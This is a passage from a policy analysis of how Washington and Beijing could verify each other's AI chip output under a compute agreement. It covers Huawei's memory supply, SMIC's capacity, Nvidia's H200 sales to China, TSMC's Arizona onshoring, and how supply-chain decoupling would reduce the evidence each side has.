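American officials would probably object that an error of 198,000 H100e is more than a fifth of Huawei's output, whereas Beijing would know Nvidia's output to within 1 percent. This difference matters little under a freeze, but it could ruin an agreement that gave both countries the same ceiling. American officials would also worry about hidden packaging lines. Short-notice inspections could help, provided that China could not veto them. Scher and colleagues' draft would let China block such inspections, because the executive council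 approves them by consensus and China has a seat on it.

The inventory would be harder for Washington to accept. An honest list would include memory smuggled in after the export controls took effect, and Beijing would not provide one if it expected the United States to pursue the suppliers. Washington could offer an amnesty for anything in the first inventory, as tax authorities sometimes do, but many members of Congress would see that as a reward for breaking American law.

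Beijing would first complain that Americans could enter Chinese plants while Chinese monitors could not enter TSMC. The agreement could let Chinese engineers help design the counting devices and dismantle a random sample of them, and let Beijing reject any inspector it distrusted. Chinese officials might still prefer to rely on their own spies in Taiwan. They would also want Washington to promise not to use SMIC's die counts to design new export controls, but no president could guarantee that a successor would keep that promise.

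Beijing would also dislike giving Taipei the power to disrupt a US-Chinese agreement by shutting out the inspectors. One remedy would be to assume that a plant ran at full capacity during any period without monitoring, and to count all of its output toward the American total. The four largest American chip designers used about 87 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in 2025, so this rule would have raised their count by about 15 percent. It would be much harsher on China if negotiators applied it to SMIC. At the yields assumed above, if SMIC used all its advanced wafers for Ascend 950 dies, it could supply enough for nearly 12 times as many chips as Huawei is likely to make this year.

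## How Chinese self-sufficiency and American onshoring would change what each side sees

Some of the best evidence about Huawei's output comes from records Beijing can't alter, which are kept by foreign suppliers such as Samsung and ASML. Those records will become less useful as Chinese companies learn to make what these suppliers sell. The United States is also moving some chip production home from Taiwan and South Korea, which could eventually deprive Beijing of the same kind of evidence.

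### The traces that fade first

| Foreign trace | What it helps outsiders estimate | Chinese replacement | When it probably fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies made by TSMC | Output of older Ascend chips | Dies from SMIC | When Huawei stops making the 910C |
| Stockpiled Samsung memory | Total output of the chips that use it | HBM from CXMT and XMC | During 2026 |
| Licensed Nvidia sales | Additions to China's stock of chips | Ascends and other Chinese chips | Since October 2026, unless sales resume |
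| Imported bonding machines | Growth in advanced packaging | Machines from Naura and others | No clear date |
| Imported scanners and their servicing | The upper limit on advanced wafers | Chinese scanners | After 2030, or sooner if a ban ends servicing |

Foreign memory matters most at present. According to Epoch AI's figures, nearly all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025 contain it, and chips that contain it will provide about 42 percent of the computing power Huawei produces in 2026. Samsung's records could therefore help check nearly two-thirds of Huawei's output over the two years. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend on Chinese memory and whatever it can smuggle.

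CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, applied for a Shanghai stock listing in December 2025. A listed company has to publish accounts, but CXMT could report its HBM sales together with its much larger sales of ordinary memory. Chinese regulators would also oversee those accounts.

The TSMC dies will disappear from new products at about the same time, because the Ascend 950 uses smaller dies of a different design. Laboratories will still be able to take Huawei's chips apart. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of the Kirin 9030 phone processor revealed how far SMIC still trails foreign rivals in efficiency. But no foreign company has a count of SMIC's dies, whereas TSMC knows how many of the old dies it shipped.

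### Forecasts of Chinese output

Epoch AI has forecast how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out the stockpile, smuggled memory and the slower memory in the 950PR. The forecast starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will process for HBM each month. The last column of the table accounts for the five-month production delay in Epoch's model and assumes that CXMT's rate grows steadily from one year's end to the next.

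| Year | HBM wafers a month at year's end | Yearly total at that rate | Wafers that end up in chips finished that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 360,000 | About 100,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 660,000 | About 390,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 1.2 million | About 730,000 |

Multiplying the 2028 rate by twelve would overestimate that year's supply by nearly two-thirds. If CXMT expanded six months late, the last figure in the forecast would fall by about a quarter.

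Epoch expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to drop from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028, as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba make more of their own chips. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei. On these assumptions, the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM would provide just under 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in 2028, up from about 0.12 million in 2026. Nvidia's output in 2028 would be nearly 100 million H100e.

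Huawei's total output may barely grow in 2027. If its output of chips with Chinese HBM rises in line with wafer supply, it will reach about 0.43 million H100e. Another 750,000 units of the 950PR would add 0.38 million, for a total of 0.81 million, slightly less than Epoch's estimate for 2026. Better yields or more smuggling could easily change that. If China declared no growth in 2027, the United States would have trouble telling a real memory shortage from hidden growth.

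Huawei has also changed its plans since Epoch's forecast. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, reports that the company now expects its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. As long as memory limits production, a better chip raises total computing power only if it gets more out of each gigabyte. Ma also reports that CXMT has begun mass production of a new generation of ordinary memory, so Huawei could make more chips like the 950PR without importing anything.

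Forecasts for 2030 are much less certain. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30 percent of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in a year. Epoch also cites a lower estimate of total Chinese memory capacity, 1.4 million wafers a month. At the same HBM share, Huawei's output would be roughly 8 to 13 million H100e.

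Washington could tolerate a 50 percent error today, but the same error would be serious at a scale of 15 million H100e. It would amount to 7.5 million H100e, about a third of what Nvidia is likely to make this year.

Memory would probably no longer be the best thing to count. Making 12 to 18 million H100e a year from Ascend 950DTs would take about 60,000 to 90,000 advanced logic wafers a month, assuming 82 good dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 80 percent. SMIC's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 was well below that, at 45,000 a month, so by 2030 the tightest limit on Chinese output could be the number of wafers that SMIC and Huawei's own fabs can process. Outsiders estimate that number poorly.

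### SMIC's expansion and Chinese lithography

SMIC is expanding quickly, but there is little evidence of how quickly. In a newsletter article, *Two Can Play at That Game*, Jordamøn (2026) says that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and was running a pilot 5-nanometre line. China reportedly wants to increase advanced output fivefold, which would raise it from Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 wafers a month to as many as 100,000. That would be enough for Epoch's optimistic scenario if yields were good and most of the wafers went to AI chips.

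SMIC seems to have little spare capacity now. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, say that SMIC's capacity limits China's chip designers more immediately than their ability to design chips does. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC used 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter. That figure includes SMIC's older chips, so its advanced lines could have been fuller or emptier.

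Shortages are useful evidence because they are hard to hide from customers. If SMIC diverted a large number of wafers to a secret programme, other designers would wait longer or pay more. According to Ma, SMIC's Zhao Haijun described an industry view that capacity will be very tight in 2027 and stay so until mid-2028 or later. But a shortage shows only that demand exceeds supply, and demand for AI chips is growing so fast that the effect of a secret programme might be hard to notice.

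SMIC's accounts won't show how many AI chips it makes. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) breaks the company's revenue down by use into smartphones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connected devices, and industry and cars, with no separate category for AI chips. Huawei's own fabs, which operate under other companies' names, are even harder to track.

Imports of lithography scanners will probably remain useful for longer than any other foreign trace. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to produce its own advanced scanners until after 2030. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a state-backed toolmaker, says several of its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines and run over 92 percent of the time. But these are "dry" machines, which can print a chip's coarser layers but can't replace immersion scanners on the finest ones.

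The ten million figure probably also counts the same wafers more than once, because toolmakers usually count every pass a wafer makes through a scanner. At 165 passes an hour, one machine running 92 percent of the time would handle 1.3 million passes a year, so eight machines could reach 10 million.

Even a few domestic machines could make import data a less reliable guide to Chinese output. If they took over the coarse layers, the same imported scanners could spend more time on the fine layers and support a larger number of advanced wafers. Analysts who missed the change would set the upper limit on output too low.

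### What equipment sales still reveal

Huawei's plans for the end of the decade depend on another group of imported machines. Its LogicFolding technique stacks two layers of logic and connects them by hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper pads without solder. Huawei is starting with phone processors in 2026 and doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. US export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers, so Chinese companies can buy them openly.

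The Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies onto a wafer, reports its revenue from China every quarter. Epoch AI found that China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Besi's total orders that quarter were a record €250 million, more than double the total a year earlier. The number of hybrid bonders ordered more than doubled again in early 2026.

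These figures suggest that Chinese packaging firms are investing heavily, but they don't show what the firms will make. Besi also sells other machines, and its order totals include customers outside China. China's share can also rise when sales elsewhere fall. Some buyers may want the machines for memory, since the Chinese manufacturer YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips.

LogicFolding depends most on machines that bond two whole wafers together. The main supplier is EV Group, a privately owned Austrian company that, according to Epoch, makes no public financial disclosures. Epoch thinks its sales to China have probably risen over the past two years but has no figures to prove it. Trade statistics are a partial substitute, but they group these bonders with many other chipmaking machines. The bonders don't need an American export licence, so Washington has no licence applications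 to count.

Even an exact list of machines would be a poor guide to the number of finished chips, because the same bonding machines could produce many working phone processors or very few working AI chips. Epoch calculates that if 70 percent of a phone processor's dies work, about half of two-layer stacks will work. At the same defect density, only about 1 percent of stacks built from the largest AI dies would work, before counting any bonding failures.

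China is also developing replacements. The toolmaker Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Hwatsing makes the machines that polish wafers before bonding. Both companies are listed in China, so analysts will still have some accounts to read. But foreign officials will no longer be able to question the supplier or inspect its sales records.

### Nvidia's lost sales to China

Nvidia's legal sales of AI chips to China have nearly disappeared, briefly recovered and stopped again. In the quarter to July 2025, customers with Chinese billing addresses bought $2.8 billion of the company's products, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune (2025) reported in November that Nvidia's data centre sales to China were "essentially nil" by the next quarter.

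Washington began allowing sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026, but Beijing held them up. Jordamøn reports that Chinese customs agents were ordered to block the chips and that the two governments' rules conflicted. The US required the H200s to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only abroad. Li found in July that Washington had licensed more buyers but hardly any chips had arrived (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

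Nvidia's first shipments of H200 chips to China brought in less than 1 percent of its $89 billion data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). Nvidia forecast no data centre computing revenue from China for the following quarter, but then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there. In November, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and didn't explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

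Epoch gives a price range of $25,000 to $32,000 for the similar H100. At those prices, $2.4 billion would pay for roughly 75,000 to 96,000 chips. AsiaOne also cites a report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. Those would be worth at least $15 billion, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as licensed sales to China. Many may be among the 700,000 unsold H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025.

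Licensed chips are unusually easy for Washington to count. Only ten Chinese companies had approval to buy H200s, and American officials could compare their licences with Nvidia's sales. Customs officers also had a record of chips that entered the United States on their way to China, because those chips were subject to a 25 percent tariff. Licences alone are a less reliable guide to the count, because approved buyers may never receive their chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, pressed his staff to speed up approvals, so officials may also have had little time to check the applications.

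Suppose China let in the 600,000 H200s, each worth one H100e, and Washington could estimate Huawei's annual output of 0.88 million H100e only to within 50 percent. China would gain 1.48 million H100e that year instead of 0.88 million, and Washington's possible error would fall from 50 percent to 30 percent of the total. The error would still be 0.44 million H100e, because Washington would learn nothing new about Huawei's output from counting Nvidia's chips.

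Nvidia sales would reduce that amount only if they led Huawei to make fewer chips, which Beijing is trying to prevent. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) argues that Chinese officials want to protect domestic chipmakers and no longer trust Washington to keep allowing sales. It compares the policy with China's long exclusion of Visa and Mastercard, which gave the Chinese payment network time to develop. Jordamøn adds that Shanghai and other cities have begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese suppliers.

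For now, Huawei will probably make as many chips as its memory supply allows whether or not Nvidia sells in China. Refusing H200s therefore keeps China's total stock smaller, which many American officials would consider more important than a better count. The loss of visibility will matter more later in the decade, if Chinese factories can make enough chips to replace the ones Nvidia would have sold.

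Brookings said in June that American companies had "exactly zero market share" in China's AI chip market and no prospect of regaining their old position. The H200 sales a few months later showed that trade could restart quickly, even if only for one quarter. American policy could also change again. *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) describes a White House that wants steady relations with Beijing and an incoming Democratic-led Congress that is likely to tighten chip controls.

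### Bringing American chip production home

The American supply chain is moving onshore more slowly than China is replacing foreign parts in its own. TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and in October 2025 TSMC and Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. At the start of 2026, TSMC was building a third Arizona fab and planned to begin 3-nanometre production at its second in the second half of 2027. It says about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will eventually be in Arizona, which would leave most of the rest in Taiwan.

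Packaging and memory are further behind. When the first Blackwell wafer came off the Arizona line, its dies had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The American packaging company Amkor broke ground on an Arizona campus that month and expected to start production in early 2028. Micron planned to produce the first memory wafers at its new Idaho fab in 2027. SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana to assemble HBM from 2028, but it would still make the memory dies in South Korea. The leading American AI chips are therefore unlikely to be made entirely in the United States before 2028, and most will probably depend on Asian plants for years after that.

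Moving a plant to Arizona gives Washington more power over it. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked chipmakers around the world for data about their orders and inventories. TSMC replied but withheld information about individual customers. American officials could demand much more from a plant on US territory, by subpoena if necessary. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law that Congress has to renew periodically, to make companies report large AI computing clusters.

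Washington could also open an Arizona plant to foreign inspectors without Taipei's permission. It would probably need a new law, and the owner might resist. Under the 1998 US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, officials have to seek a warrant if a site's owner refuses an inspection. Even so, this would be easier than getting Beijing, Taipei and Washington to agree on access to a fab in Taiwan.

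Who owns a plant may matter more to Beijing than where it is. TSMC includes its Arizona subsidiary in its monthly revenue reports, so Beijing would keep that check on American output. Chinese hackers who got into TSMC's headquarters might also find production data from Arizona. Chinese agents would have more trouble recruiting staff in Arizona than in Taiwan, but they would learn more about the site from local permits and satellite images.

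A supply chain of American companies would be harder for Beijing to check. Intel makes advanced chips in Arizona and packages chips in New Mexico, while Micron makes HBM. Washington awarded Intel up to $3 billion in 2024 to make chips for the military and took a stake of about 10 percent in the company in 2025. If Intel and Micron made the parts for a secret government programme, no Taiwanese or Korean company would have a record of them. No such AI chip programme is publicly known, but Beijing would have to consider the possibility.

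Onshoring would also remove some customs records. As long as dies from Arizona go to Taiwan for packaging, customs officials on both sides can record the shipments in each direction. Once Arizona has enough packaging plants, a chip could go from wafer to American data centre without leaving the country.

### Two closed supply chains or continued trade

If China made nearly all its own memory, tools and AI chips by the early 2030s, and American companies made most of theirs at home, the Taiwan problem would be much smaller. Each government could open the relevant plants to inspection on its own authority. Beijing would also have less reason to fear an honest declaration, because it would have few foreign suppliers left to protect and American officials could do less damage with what they learned.

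The disadvantage is that each government would control nearly all the evidence about its own production. Inspectors could compare SMIC's records of dies with CXMT's records of memory, but both companies are under Beijing's authority. If either government expelled the inspectors, the other would have to rely on satellites, spies and whatever chips it could buy.

If trade continued, China might still make most of its own AI chips but buy foreign tools and some Nvidia chips, while American companies kept using plants in Taiwan and South Korea. Inspections would need the consent of more governments. Chinese companies would also have more to hide, because Washington could still cut off their suppliers. But third countries would hold records that either side could compare with a declaration, and those records would remain if inspections stopped.

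Chinese exports could create new evidence. If Huawei sold Ascends abroad, foreign customs officials would count them and laboratories could buy larger samples. CXMT's foreign customers would learn about the quality and supply of its memory. Brookings reports that American policymakers are considering restrictions on US and allied companies' access to Chinese memory chips, which would limit what those companies could learn.

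Beijing could lose more from closed supply chains than Washington. Epoch's rough figures for 2028 are 100 million H100e from Nvidia and 1 million from Huawei. Suppose continued trade lets Beijing count Nvidia's output to within 5 percent and Washington count Huawei's to within 30 percent, and that closing both supply chains raises those errors to 15 and 60 percent. Beijing's uncertainty would then grow from 5 million to 15 million H100e, and Washington's from 0.3 million to 0.6 million.

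Continued trade would make a mutual count easier, mainly because neither government would have to rely entirely on the other's records. Closed supply chains might make inspections easier to negotiate, but the inspections would have to be much more thorough. The two supply chains are also unlikely to close at the same pace. Huawei could stop using foreign memory by 2027, while Nvidia will still depend on Taiwan and South Korea. Washington would then lose some of its best evidence about China several years before Beijing lost much of its evidence about the United States.
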